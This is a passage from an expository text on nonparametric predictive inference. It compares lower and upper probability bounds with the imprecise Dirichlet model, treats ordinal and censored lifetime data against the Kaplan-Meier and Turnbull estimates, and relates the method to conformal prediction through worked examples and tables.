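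The method depends heavily on giving each colour only one segment. If blue could have many segments, each blue line might lie in its own thin segment, with other colours filling the rest of the wheel. The bounds would then be 0 and 1 for every event that is neither certain nor impossible. The wheel, like the imagined stiffnesses of the valves, cannot be measured, so no data can test the one-segment assumption.

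### Colours not yet seen

Suppose we no longer know which colours the bag holds. The probability that the next marble is purple is different from the probability that it has any colour not yet seen. Purple would have one segment, which cannot interrupt the segment of another colour, so it must lie in one of the three arcs where one observed colour changes to another. Its probability is therefore between 0 and 0.1. Unseen colours together could fill all three arcs, so the bounds for "any unseen colour" are 0 and 0.3. In general, after n observations in k categories, the upper probability that the next observation falls in any unseen category is k/n.

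The same bounds of 0 and 0.1 apply to orange, white and every other unseen colour. We could not give them all the same positive probability without limiting the number of colours. At 0.1 each, for example, eleven colours would add up to more than 1. Coolen counts it as an advantage of lower and upper probabilities that they can treat all unseen colours alike without such a limit.

The upper probability k/n depends on how many categories have appeared but not on how often each one did. Suppose we draw 1,000 marbles and see 100 colours. If each colour appeared ten times, there are probably few others, but if one appeared 901 times and the other 99 once each, there may well be many more. The upper probability that the next marble has a new colour is 0.1 in both cases.

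### Events that combine colours

The upper probability of "blue or green" is 0.8, which is less than the sum of the two colours' upper probabilities, 0.9, because the two arcs between the red lines must be red. The lower probability is 0.5, because an unseen colour might fill the arc between blue and green.

With four or more colours, the bounds also depend on the colours' order around the wheel. In one of Coolen and Augustin's examples, six draws give 2 blue, 2 green, 1 red and 1 purple. If red and purple are neighbours, they can fill at most three of the six arcs, but if blue and green separate them, they can fill four. The order is unknown, so the upper probability of "red or purple" is 4/6. In general, the method calculates the bounds for every possible order, then takes the smallest lower probability and the largest upper one.

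This step has a mathematical cost. For any single arrangement, the bounds are totally monotone, like those from A(n). Coolen and Augustin report that the bounds over all arrangements only satisfy a weaker condition called two-monotonicity:

L(E or F) + L(E and F) ≥ L(E) + L(F)

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Bayesians usually forecast categories with a Dirichlet distribution, a prior for shares that add up to 1. This is equivalent to adding s imaginary marbles to the real ones, in colour proportions the forecaster chooses. If 6 of the 10 real marbles and a fraction t of the imaginary ones are blue, the forecast for blue is (6 + st)/(10 + s). A uniform prior adds one imaginary marble of each colour, so it gives blue a probability of 7/13 ≈ 0.54 if the bag has three possible colours and 7/20 = 0.35 if it has ten. The forecast therefore depends on the number of possible colours, which the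 forecaster may not know.

Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, to remove this dependence. He keeps s fixed and considers every way of dividing the s imaginary marbles. The lower probability of a category seen a times comes from giving it none of them, and the upper probability from giving it all of them:

L = a/(n + s) and U = (a + s)/(n + s)

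With no data, the bounds are 0 and 1 for any value of s. The table compares the model, using s = 1, with NPI for the ten marbles.

| The next marble is | NPI | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.545 to 0.636 |
| red | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.273 to 0.364 |
| green | 0 to 0.2 | 0.091 to 0.182 |
| blue or green | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.636 to 0.727 |
| purple | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.091 |
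| any unseen colour | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.091 |

The Dirichlet bounds are narrower in every row. For blue, red and green, they equal the NPI bounds we would get if we recorded only whether each marble had that colour.

With many observations and few categories, the two methods nearly agree. If 600 of 1,000 marbles are blue, the probability that the next marble is blue is 0.599 to 0.601 under NPI and 0.5994 to 0.6004 under the Dirichlet model. The methods can still disagree about unseen colours. If the 1,000 marbles come in 100 colours, the upper probability that the next marble has an unseen colour is 0.1 under NPI and about 0.001 under the Dirichlet model.

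### Which answers are too confident

Coolen and Augustin list several objections to the Dirichlet model that statisticians raised when discussing Walley's paper, some of which Walley shared. After one marble is drawn from a bag, the lower probability that the next one has the same colour is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. Many would think these values high if they knew nothing about the bag before the draw, and NPI gives 0 instead.

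Another objection to the Dirichlet model is that its forecast for unseen colours does not depend on how varied the data are. If ten draws gave ten different colours, most people would expect more new ones than if all ten were blue. For s = 1 the model gives a probability of 0 to 0.091 in both cases, whether the forecast is for one unseen colour, such as purple, or for all unseen colours together. For all unseen colours together, NPI gives 0 to 0.1 when all ten draws are blue and 0 to 1 when all ten differ.

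Coolen and Augustin accept that their bounds may sometimes be too cautious, but consider this the lesser fault. They also grant that the Dirichlet model is more widely useful, because it can include prior knowledge and be used to draw inferences about the true shares of the colours. Their own formulas cover only the next observation, which is enough for some purposes, such as the classification trees in *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees*.

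### Dividing categories more finely

Suppose a second person sorts the same ten marbles but splits the six blue ones into 3 light blue and 3 dark blue. With four categories instead of three, the NPI upper probability for "red or green" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because light blue and dark blue can now separate red from green on both sides. The Dirichlet model gives 4/11 to 5/11 (0.364 to 0.455) however anyone divides the blue marbles.

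Walley's representation invariance principle requires this stability. The probability of an event should not depend on the categories used to record the event and the data. Many writers find the principle compelling. *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities* (de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz, 2015) builds its theory on a stronger form of it and two further conditions. One of these is specificity, which means that for certain questions about a few categories, a model of those categories alone gives the same answer as the full model. The paper proves that the Dirichlet model's forecasts of the next observation are the most cautious ones that meet all three conditions.

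Coolen and Augustin replace Walley's principle with two weaker ones:

- Forecasts from different ways of recording the same data must not conflict, which means that their intervals must overlap.
- A finer division must never give narrower bounds for an event that both divisions can describe.

If every forecast were a single number, the first of these would be the same as Walley's principle, because two numbers agree only if they are equal. Coolen and Augustin compare finer categories to extra parameters in a statistical model, which capture more detail but leave less information about each part. They add that once someone has recorded the marbles only as blue, a forecast should not be judged as if the shades were known.

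This defence works better for events that involve blue than for "red or green", because it is hard to see why the shades of the blue marbles should affect the probability of red or green. *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories* (Coolen and Augustin, 2007) avoids this effect by treating light and dark blue as parts of one blue segment, so they cannot separate red from green. The upper probability of "red or green" then returns to 0.5, and the bounds for blue stay at 0.5 and 0.7. If we learn that the next marble is blue, we can forecast its shade by applying circular A(6) to the six blue marbles alone, which gives light blue a probability between 2/6 and 4/6.

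The user must still decide which categories are parts of a larger one. Sorting the marbles into blue, red and green leaves little doubt, but a doctor could group symptoms in several defensible ways and get different bounds. *Nonparametric predictive inference for subcategory data*, by Baker, Coolen-Schrijner and colleagues, gives general formulas for sub-categories, including cases where their number is unknown.

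### Choosing s

The Dirichlet model has no such problem with groupings, but it requires a value for s. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains the choice by considering extreme values of s. As s approaches 0, the model learns too quickly, and after one blue marble it gives blue a probability of 1. As s grows without limit, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 whatever the data.

Between these extremes, Bernard wants s large enough for the interval to contain the answers of the usual methods, but small enough to keep it informative. It must be at least 1 to include the answer from a well-known prior that divides one imaginary marble evenly among the colours, and also to agree with some standard frequentist results for yes-or-no data. Including the uniform prior's answer would require s to be as large as the number of colours, but Bernard considers that prior's results unreasonable when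 there are many categories. He suggests 1 or 2, mentions newer arguments for 2 when there are many categories, and describes the problem as "not settled yet".

The choice of s matters in small samples. For the ten marbles, raising s from 1 to 2 raises the upper probability of green from 0.18 to 0.25 and that of any unseen colour from 0.09 to 0.17. NPI has no constant to choose, but its results depend on the one-segment assumption and on the division into categories.

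### When the number of categories is known

Sometimes we know how many categories there are, even if we have not seen them all. This rules out some arrangements of the wheel, so it can narrow NPI's bounds but never widen them. For the ten marbles, the formulas in Coolen and Augustin's 2007 paper give these results:

| Colours in the bag | Blue or green | Any unseen colour |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0.6 to 0.8 | exactly 0 |
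| four | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.1 |
| five | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 |
| six or more, or unknown | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 |

If blue, red and green are the only colours, no other colour can lie between blue and green, so the arc where they meet must belong to one of them. This raises the lower probability of "blue or green" from 0.5 to 0.6. With more colours, an unseen one can fill that arc. Three unseen colours can fill all three arcs between observed colours, so knowing of a fourth makes no difference.

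Knowing that the bag contains only three colours doesn't change the bounds for a single observed colour. Green's lower probability is still 0, because all the arcs beside the green line might belong to its neighbours.

When there are only two categories, Coolen and Augustin recommend going back to the line. The line then requires no arbitrary choice of order, because each category is at one end whichever way round we place them. For 6 blue marbles and 4 others, the line gives blue a probability between 6/11 and 7/11 (0.545 and 0.636), while the wheel gives 0.5 to 0.7.

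### Ordered categories

Pain ratings, degrees of agreement in a survey and stages of a disease have an order. Elkhafifi (2012), in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Ordinal Data and Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, stresses that a forecast should use it. Coolen, Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen-Maturi (2013), in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Ordinal Data*, therefore again use a line, imagining that each observation has an unseen position on it and that the categories are neighbouring intervals in their known order. Ordinary A(n) then applies to the unseen positions.

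Suppose ten patients rate their pain as mild, moderate or severe, and the counts are 6, 3 and 1. The patients divide the line into 11 gaps. The gap below the lowest mild patient and the five gaps between mild patients must be mild. The gap between the highest mild patient and the lowest moderate one could be either. The probability that the next patient reports mild pain is therefore between 6/11 and 7/11. The table compares the results with those of a wheel with three known categories, which ignores their order.

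| The next patient's pain is | Ordered line | Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.545 to 0.636 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| moderate | 0.182 to 0.364 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| severe | 0.091 to 0.182 | 0 to 0.2 |
| moderate or severe | 0.364 to 0.455 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| mild or severe | 0.636 to 0.818 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Knowing the order of the categories roughly halves the imprecision for events at one end of the scale, such as "moderate or severe". It helps little with "moderate" or "mild or severe", because each has two uncertain gaps on the line and two uncertain arcs on the wheel. Severe pain has a positive lower probability although only one patient reported it, because any value above that patient's position on the line must also be severe. A middle category seen once would have a lower probability of 0.

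*Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Multiple Future Ordinal Observations* (Alharbi, 2025) extends the method to several future observations by counting orderings, as in the valve example. Two new patients can fall among the ten old ones in 66 equally probable orderings. Both new patients must have moderate or severe pain in 10 of these orderings and can have it in 15, so the bounds on the probability that both do are about 0.15 and 0.23. The number of orderings grows quickly, reaching about 10¹⁷ for 30 past and 30 future patients. For events without a convenient formula, Alharbi draws orderings at random and estimates the lower bound from the share in which the event must happen and the upper bound from the share in which it can.

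## Forecasting when some past values are only partly known

Suppose a plant bought four pumps of the same type. Three failed after 2, 6 and 9 months. The plant sold the fourth after 4 months, while it was still working. A(n) requires a sorted list of past lifetimes, but the sold pump has no definite place in that list because it may have failed a week after the sale or may still be running.

The sold pump's lifetime is a censored observation, meaning that we know only a range that contains it. It is right-censored, because we know only that it exceeds 4 months. A lifetime is left-censored if we know only that it is below some value, for example because the pump had already failed by its first inspection. If a pump was working at one inspection and broken at the next, its lifetime is interval-censored.

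### Why the simple remedies fail

If the plant left out the sold pump, A(3) would give the next pump a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 of lasting more than 5 months. But leaving out censored pumps removes more long lifetimes than short ones, because a pump that lasts longer is more likely to be sold before it fails. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes the same problem with five-year survival. Patients followed for less than five years would count only if they died, which inflates the death rate. Leaving out the others also wastes information, because a patient last seen alive after 4 years and 11 months almost certainly reached five years.

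Counting the sale as a failure at 4 months is worse in this example, because it replaces a lifetime with a smaller number and lowers the bounds to 0.4 and 0.6.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the first of these distortions by simulating 1,000 lifetimes, about 31% of them right-censored. The true median was 25.0. Dropping the censored cases gave an estimate of 22.1, while the standard correction, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, gave 25.1. The true 75th percentile was 35.4, but the estimate without the censored cases was 30.4.

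### M-functions

NPI handles censored data with an M-function, which assigns probability masses to intervals without specifying where in its interval each mass lies. When the data are exact, the intervals are the gaps between observations, which don't overlap, but censored data can produce overlapping intervals. For example, one mass might lie between 2 and 6 months and another between 4 and 6.

The bounds work as they did for gaps, except that we add up masses instead of counting gaps.

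### Sharing the mass of a right-censored value

*Nonparametric predictive inference with right-censored data* (Coolen and Yan, 2004) extends A(n) to such data. Its assumption concerns the units at risk, those still working just before the censoring. When the plant sold a pump at 4 months, the units at risk were that pump and the two that later failed at 6 and 9 months.

If we know only that some exchangeable lifetimes exceed 4 months, those lifetimes are still exchangeable. The sold pump is therefore equally likely to be the shortest-lived, the middle one or the longest-lived of the three. Coolen and Yan assume that this remains true once we know that the other two failed at 6 and 9 months. The probability is then 1/3 that the sold pump fails between 4 and 6 months, 1/3 that it fails between 6 and 9, and 1/3 that it fails after 9. A(n) involves the same step from ranks to observed values,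 so Coolen and Yan's assumption is also a post-data one.

Each of the four past lifetimes adds a mass of 1/5 to the forecast for the next pump. If the sold pump had failed at 5 months, it would have split the gap from 2 to 6 and added its 1/5 to the piece from 5 to 6. We don't know the month, but if the pump failed before 6 months, this mass would lie somewhere between 4 and 6. The probability of such a failure is 1/3, so we put a mass of 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15 there, and another 1/15 in each of the two later gaps.

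| Interval, in months | Mass from the failures | Share of the sold pump's mass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3/15 | none | 3/15 |
| 2 to 6 | 3/15 | none | 3/15 |
| 4 to 6 | none | 1/15 | 1/15 |
| 6 to 9 | 3/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 |
| over 9 | 3/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 |

The lower probability that the next pump lasts more than 5 months is 8/15 ≈ 0.53, the total probability of the last two intervals, which lie entirely above 5 months. The upper probability is 12/15 = 0.8, because it also includes the intervals from 2 to 6 and from 4 to 6 months, which lie only partly above 5.

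When several values are censored, the later ones also pass on the probability mass they received from the earlier ones. Yan's doctoral thesis behind the article, *Nonparametric predictive inference with right-censored data* (2002), gives an example with failures at 3, 6, 8 and 9 and censoring at 4 and 7. Each of the six observations starts with mass 5/35. Five units are at risk at time 4, so the 5/35 of the censored unit splits into five parts of 1/35, and the four units that remain now hold 6/35 each. Three units are at risk at time 7, so the 6/35 of the censored unit splits into three parts of 2/35. The failures at 8 and 9 end with 8/35 each. In general, a censoring with k units at risk multiplies the mass of every remaining unit by (k + 1)/k.

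The assumption is that censoring is unrelated to how long the unit would have lasted. Yan states it as each unit at risk being equally likely to be censored next. If the plant sold the pump because it had started to rattle, the pump would probably have failed sooner than the other two. We could then still say that its lifetime exceeds 4 months, and let its whole mass of 1/5 fall anywhere above that. The bounds on the probability of lasting more than 5 months would widen to 0.4 and 0.8, so the assumption raises the lower bound by about 0.13.

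### Comparison with the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers usually analyse right-censored data with the method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates the survival function, the share of the population that lasts beyond each time. At every failure, the estimate falls by the fraction of units at risk that failed. One of four pumps failed at 2 months, so the estimate drops to 3/4. One of the two pumps still at risk failed at 6 months, so the estimate drops to 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. The last pump failed at 9 months, which brings the estimate to 0. The estimate for lasting more than 5 months is 0.75.

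| Method | Lasts more than 5 months | Lasts more than 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Sold pump left out | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Sale counted as a failure | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Sold pump's mass anywhere above 4 months | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Coolen and Yan | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Coolen reports that the Kaplan-Meier estimate always lies between the lower and upper survival probabilities. It stays below the upper probability because a failure with k units at risk multiplies the estimate by (k − 1)/k and the upper probability by the larger factor k/(k + 1). Loots and Coolen showed that the lower probability is n/(n + 1) times the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplied by a further 1 − 1/k² for each earlier censoring with k units at risk. For the pumps at 5 months, the lower probability is 4/5 × 3/4 × 8/9 = 8/15.

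The methods differ most beyond the last failure. The Kaplan-Meier estimate gives a pump no chance of lasting more than 9 months, because the last failure happened then, whereas Coolen and Yan's assumption gives it a 4/15 chance. This is more than the 1/5 that A(4) always assigns above the largest value, because the sold pump might have lasted longer than 9 months.

The bounds also reflect how much censoring there was. Yan calculates them for 30 patients with cervical cancer. Five of the 16 patients on the standard treatment were censored, as were 9 of the 14 on a new treatment. The bounds on the probability of surviving more than 300 days are 0.65 and 0.71 on the standard treatment and 0.87 and 0.93 on the new one. For more than 1,500 days, they are 0.10 and 0.20 on the standard treatment, but 0 and 0.53 on the new one. Only five patients on the new treatment are known to have died, and none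 of the others was observed for more than 1,476 days, so the data provide very little information about later survival.

In an earlier method, Mark Berliner and Hill moved each censoring time back to the previous failure so that A(n) alone was enough. Yan shows how this can distort a forecast, using eight units, of which three failed at times 2, 3 and 12 and five were censored between 9 and 11.5. Six units were still working at time 8, but moving the five censorings back to time 3 and spreading the probability evenly between 3 and 12 gives the next unit only a 0.56 chance of lasting beyond 8. Coolen and Yan's bounds on that chance are 0.67 and 0.78.

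### Values known only to lie between two inspections

Failures in interval-censored data can be dated at the inspection that revealed them, but this can bias the results. *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach*, a study of ways to measure the lifespan of laboratory worms, found in simulations that it lengthens the average lifespan by about half the time between inspections, or 1.5 days with a check every three days. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* uses either the date of that inspection or the midpoint of the interval, partly because existing software can then calculate standard errors. The midpoint avoids most of the error if failures are spread evenly between inspections, but it treats a guess as an exact value.

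Coolen and Yan had already extended NPI to parts that are all inspected on the same dates. Loots and Coolen then developed a method for intervals of any width, mixed with exact, left-censored and right-censored values. It begins with a sharing rule:

1. Give each of the n observations a mass of 1/(n + 1).
2. For each censored observation, find the observations whose ranges lie wholly inside its own, and count the observation itself as one of them.
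3. Divide its mass equally among them, starting with the censored observation that has the most.

Each observation's final mass starts at the lower end of its range and stops at the upper end. A further 1/(n + 1) starts at zero, and another 1/(n + 1) stops at infinity. The lower probability of lasting beyond t is the total mass that starts above t, and the upper probability is the total mass that stops above t.

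Suppose one pump failed at 5 months, another at 10, and a third at some time between inspections at 1 and 8 months. Each pump starts with probability 1/4. Only the failure at 5 months lies between 1 and 8, so half of the third pump's probability moves to it, leaving the third pump with 1/8 and the failure at 5 with 3/8. The lower probability that the next pump lasts more than 6 months is the 1/4 at 10 months. The upper probability adds the third pump's 1/8 and the 1/4 that stops at infinity, giving 5/8. Without sharing, the upper probability would be 3/4.

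For right-censored data, the rule gives exactly Coolen and Yan's masses. The range of the pump sold at 4 months extends from 4 months to infinity, so it contains the failures at 6 and 9 months.

### What exchangeability supports

Coolen and Yan's argument does not apply to interval-censored data, because there is no single moment at which the censored unit joins the others still at risk. Loots and Coolen therefore separate the parts of their method that have another justification from the parts they only propose.

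The most cautious approach is to apply A(n) to every set of exact values that the ranges allow and take the widest bounds. Loots and Coolen describe the result as the widest statement that exchangeability alone supports. These bounds are also valid when censoring is related to lifetime, as with the rattling pump.

Under a stronger assumption, the ordering rule, all orderings of past and future values that the ranges allow are equally probable. In the example, the third pump could have failed before or after the one that failed at 5 months, and the next pump can take any of four places in either ordering, which makes eight cases. Counting them gives the same 1/4 and 5/8. Loots and Coolen proved that the ordering rule and the sharing rule always agree if every two ranges are either nested or disjoint. They call the ordering rule a post-data assumption, like A(n), rather than a consequence of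 exchangeability.

The sharing rule is a proposal when ranges overlap only partly. Suppose one pump failed between 1 and 5 months and another between 3 and 8. Neither range contains the other, so there is no sharing. The lower probability that the next pump lasts more than 2 months is then 1/3. The ordering rule gives 1/2 because it treats the two possible orders of failure as equally probable.

### Anchoring the bounds to the Turnbull estimate

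Bruce Turnbull's 1976 estimate is the usual counterpart of the Kaplan-Meier estimate for interval-censored data. It gives each observation an equal share of probability and divides that share among the possible places inside the observation's range, in proportion to the current estimate for each place. This produces a new estimate, and the calculation repeats until the estimate stops changing. For the pumps that failed at 5 months, at 10 months and between 1 and 8 months, it puts probability 2/3 at 5 and 1/3 at 10, because 5 is the only exactly known failure time between 1 and 8 months.

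The sharing rule's bounds do not always contain the Turnbull estimate. Loots and Coolen found an example with one exact value, 6.9, and five intervals running from 2.4 to 6.4, 3.4 to 6.8, 3.5 to 6.5, 4.7 to 5.9 and 5.6 to 7.9. For lasting beyond 5.75, the Turnbull estimate can be as low as 0.200, below the sharing rule's lower probability of 0.214. Only the last interval contains 6.9, and the sharing rule moves half of that interval's mass to 6.9. The Turnbull estimate moves only a fifth, because all five intervals overlap between 5.6 and 5.9, which makes a failure in that range more likely.

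Loots and Coolen therefore add a second M-function. It multiplies the Turnbull estimate by n/(n + 1) and leaves the remaining 1/(n + 1) free to lie anywhere, so its bounds always contain the estimate. In the example, its lower probability is 6/7 × 0.2 = 0.171. They say this M-function does not follow from exchangeability either, because it only plugs in an estimate and adds some imprecision.

The final bounds are the union of the bounds from the two M-functions, with the smaller of the two lower probabilities and the larger of the two upper ones. Each M-function has a weakness that the other lacks, and the union keeps only conclusions that both support. The calculation is fast because it does not list orderings. For exact data the union gives A(n)'s bounds, and for right-censored data it gives Coolen and Yan's. But the method's formal results cover only events of the form "lasts more than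 t".

Loots and Coolen chose to make their bounds contain the Turnbull estimate so that the bounds would relate to it as Coolen and Yan's bounds relate to the Kaplan-Meier estimate. They acknowledge that a lower probability above the Turnbull estimate would not contradict any of their assumptions.

### Simulated inspections

Loots and Coolen tested the calibration of the bounds, or how well they agree with the frequency of events over repeated use. They drew lifetimes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. Each censored unit had between two and six inspections, at random times between 0 and 15. About half the lifetimes were exact in one design, and all were censored in the other (41% left-censored, 12% right-censored and 47% interval-censored). They ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of design and sample size (10, 20 or 40), and each simulation had one new, uncensored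 lifetime to forecast.

In the easier test, a method passes if the true probability of lasting beyond a time fixed in advance lies between its average lower and upper probabilities. All the methods passed in all 18 cases. For 40 observations, none exact, the true probability of lasting beyond time 5 was 0.368. The average bounds were 0.276 and 0.493 for the union, and 0.346 and 0.385 for the M-function anchored to the Turnbull estimate.

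The harder test follows each new lifetime to check whether prediction limits calculated from the bounds hold at least as often as stated. The table gives the worst shortfall, where 0.10 means that a limit held 10 percentage points less often than stated.

| Exact lifetimes | Sample size | Union | Sharing rule alone | Anchored alone | Turnbull alone | Average width of the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
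| half | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.132 | 0.159 |
| half | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| half | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| none | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.191 | 0.358 |
| none | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.160 | 0.284 |
| none | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.228 |

The anchored M-function is too narrow because its free mass of 1/(n + 1) is too small to account for the error in the Turnbull estimate. The sharing rule alone does as well as the union for sample sizes up to 40. With 80 and 160 observations, the sharing rule's worst shortfall is 0.019, and the union's is 0.001, which is within the simulation's random error.

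Bounds of 0 and 1 would pass both tests, so width matters too. With 40 observations, none exact, the union's average width was 0.228, about what A(n) gives from three or four exact lifetimes. The union narrows slowly as observations are added. For the probability of lasting beyond 2, its average width was still 0.141 with 240 observations, compared with 0.008 for the anchored M-function alone. Loots and Coolen have no proof that the width shrinks to zero when no lifetime is exact. All the inspections were independent of the lifetimes, so the tests do not cover a study in which doctors check the sickest patients most often.

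### Diabetic patients and laboratory mice

Loots and Coolen applied the method to two sets of medical data. The larger set records how long 731 people had type 1 diabetes before developing nephropathy, a form of kidney damage. The time is exact for 595 people and interval-censored for 136. Because so many of the times are exact, the bounds are very narrow. The probability of having no nephropathy after 20.5 years is between 0.197 and 0.201 for women and between 0.237 and 0.240 for men. The Turnbull estimates are 0.197 for women and 0.238 for men.

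These narrow bounds leave out one source of uncertainty. The data are in whole years, and 97% of the intervals end in a year that is also someone's exact value, so the analyst must decide whether such a value falls inside the interval or just after it. Changing this choice moves the bounds by up to 0.011, more than twice the width of any bounds that Loots and Coolen tabulate. At 30.5 years, the change also removes a difference between men and women.

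The other data set compares mice raised in a conventional environment with mice raised free of germs. Researchers could look for lung tumours only after a mouse had died, so every onset time is either left-censored or right-censored. The table gives the probability that a mouse is still free of tumours.

| Mice | Day | Union | Turnbull | Ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conventional | 400 | 0.710 to 0.856 | 0.833 | 0.845 to 0.922 |
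| conventional | 600 | 0.702 to 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.723 to 0.785 |
| conventional | 800 | 0.330 to 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.249 to 0.414 |
| germ-free | 400 | 0.265 to 1 | 1 | 0.717 to 1 |
| germ-free | 600 | 0.262 to 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.483 to 0.741 |
| germ-free | 800 | 0.245 to 0.332 | 0.250 | 0.257 to 0.359 |

The ordering rule usually gives narrower bounds, but two of its six intervals miss the Turnbull estimate. The rule is also hard to compute, since the data for the conventional mice allow a 132-digit number of orderings. Loots and Coolen could count them only because every range in these data starts at zero or ends at infinity.

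The choice between the two methods affects the conclusion about the mice. At 600 days, the union's bounds for the two groups do not overlap, which suggests that tumours start earlier in germ-free mice, but the ordering rule's bounds overlap between 0.723 and 0.741.

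## Frequency guarantees and the link to conformal prediction

Loots and Coolen needed simulations to check the calibration of their bounds, because inspections leave the order of the lifetimes partly unknown. For exact data, much of the calibration follows from exchangeability alone, because the next value is equally likely to take any rank. If 1,000 clinics each record nine waits and then a tenth, the tenth will be the longest in about 100 of them, even if the distribution of waits differs from clinic to clinic.

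Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) call Hill's gap probabilities "posited", but a prediction interval between two past values has the same coverage rate whether or not one accepts A(n).

A similar guarantee covers events chosen in advance. Suppose a quarter of all waits last more than 40 minutes. On average, nine waits include 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 that exceed 40 minutes, so NPI's lower probability averages 0.225 and its upper probability 0.325. The true value of 0.25 lies between these averages, although the range from a single sample usually misses it.

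### Why the guarantee does not cover one particular sample

The example of the chemist's balance showed that such guarantees hold only on average. The probability that her third reading falls between the first two averages 1/3, but it was about 0.90 when the first two were 4 milligrams apart. Statisticians call a guarantee that holds on average marginal, and one that holds for the data at hand conditional.

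Williams (2023), in *Model-free generalized fiducial inference*, uses the exact distribution behind a gap's average of 1/(n + 1). If n values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the true probability W of any given gap varies from sample to sample, with

P(W > w) = (1 − w)ⁿ

For nine waits, W averages 0.1 across samples, matching A(9). But the true probability of the gap above the longest wait exceeds 0.2 in 13% of samples and is below 0.05 in 37%.

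The difference matters when a clinic reuses one sample. If it compares its next 91 patients with the old maximum of 65 minutes, it should expect 9.1 of them to wait longer. But there is a 9% chance that none will and a 12% chance that at least 20 will. Both outcomes would be extremely rare if the 91 waits were independent and each had a 10% chance of exceeding 65 minutes.

A clinic that adds each new wait to its list does better. The tenth patient sets a new record with probability 1/10, the eleventh with probability 1/11, and so on, and these events are independent. Over the same 91 patients, the clinic should expect about 2.4 new records, and its errors no longer all depend on the same nine waits. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) makes the same point about conformal prediction, whose strongest guarantees hold in the online setting, where examples arrive one at a time and the forecaster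 uses all the earlier ones.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, who also developed belief functions, set out conformal prediction in a 2005 book. It turns the guarantee about ranks into a recipe for prediction sets, and *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* credits it with the recent interest in Hill's assumption. The recipe has five steps:

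1. Choose a score that measures how unusual a value is compared with the others.
2. Take a candidate for the next value, add it to the data as if it had already occurred, and calculate the scores of all n + 1 values.
3. Calculate the candidate's p-value, which is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as its own.
4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is greater than the permitted error rate α.
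5. Repeat this for every possible candidate. The candidates kept form the prediction set.

The set excludes the next value only if that value's p-value is α or less. With nine past values and α = 0.2, this means its score is one of the two highest of the ten. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, so this happens 2 times in 10.

The simplest score is the value itself, which treats long waits as unusual. For a candidate of 40 minutes, two past waits (47 and 65) are at least as long. Counting the candidate itself, three of the ten waits are at least 40 minutes, so the p-value is 0.3. Every other candidate between 38 and 47 minutes has the same p-value.

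| Candidate wait, in minutes | Past waits at least as long | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| between 31 and 38 | 3 | 0.4 |
| between 38 and 47 | 2 | 0.3 |
| between 47 and 65 | 1 | 0.2 |
| over 65 | 0 | 0.1 |

At an error rate of 0.2, the set contains every wait up to 47 minutes. It consists of the eight lowest gaps, which have a total probability of 0.8 under A(9). At an error rate of 0.1, the set also includes the gap from 47 to 65. At 0.05, no candidate has a p-value low enough to be excluded, so the set has no upper limit.

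*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* proves that with this score the prediction set is always a union of consecutive gaps. The p-values also appear in NPI. For example, the p-value of 0.3 for a candidate of 40 minutes is NPI's upper probability for a wait of more than 40 minutes.

### Other scores give other regions

Suppose we instead score each value by its distance from the mean of all ten, so that very short waits count as unusual too. A candidate of 52 minutes raises the mean to 32.7 and lies 19.3 minutes from it. Only the waits of 12 and 65 minutes lie further away, so the p-value is 0.3. For a candidate of 60 minutes, only the wait of 65 lies further from the mean, so the p-value is 0.2. Testing every candidate at an error rate of 0.2 gives a set from 10 to 53.75 minutes.

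This set also contains the next wait 80% of the time on average, but because its ends lie inside gaps, A(9) only places its probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The forecaster's choice of score determines which sets have an exact error rate.

In conformal prediction, the user also chooses an error rate and gets a prediction set, while in NPI the user chooses an event, such as "between 20 and 35 minutes", and gets bounds on its probability. Conformal prediction assigns no probability to that event or to the individual gaps. A forecaster who wants gap probabilities has to add the assumption A(n), and then faces the dispute over coherence.

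### Bounds for any event from any score

Williams removes this difference by extending Fisher's fiducial argument. The rank of the next value's score is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. Each rank corresponds to a region made up of the candidate values whose score would have that rank. Williams gives each region a mass of 1/(n + 1), then calculates belief and plausibility, Shafer's counterparts of lower and upper probability, from these masses in the usual way.

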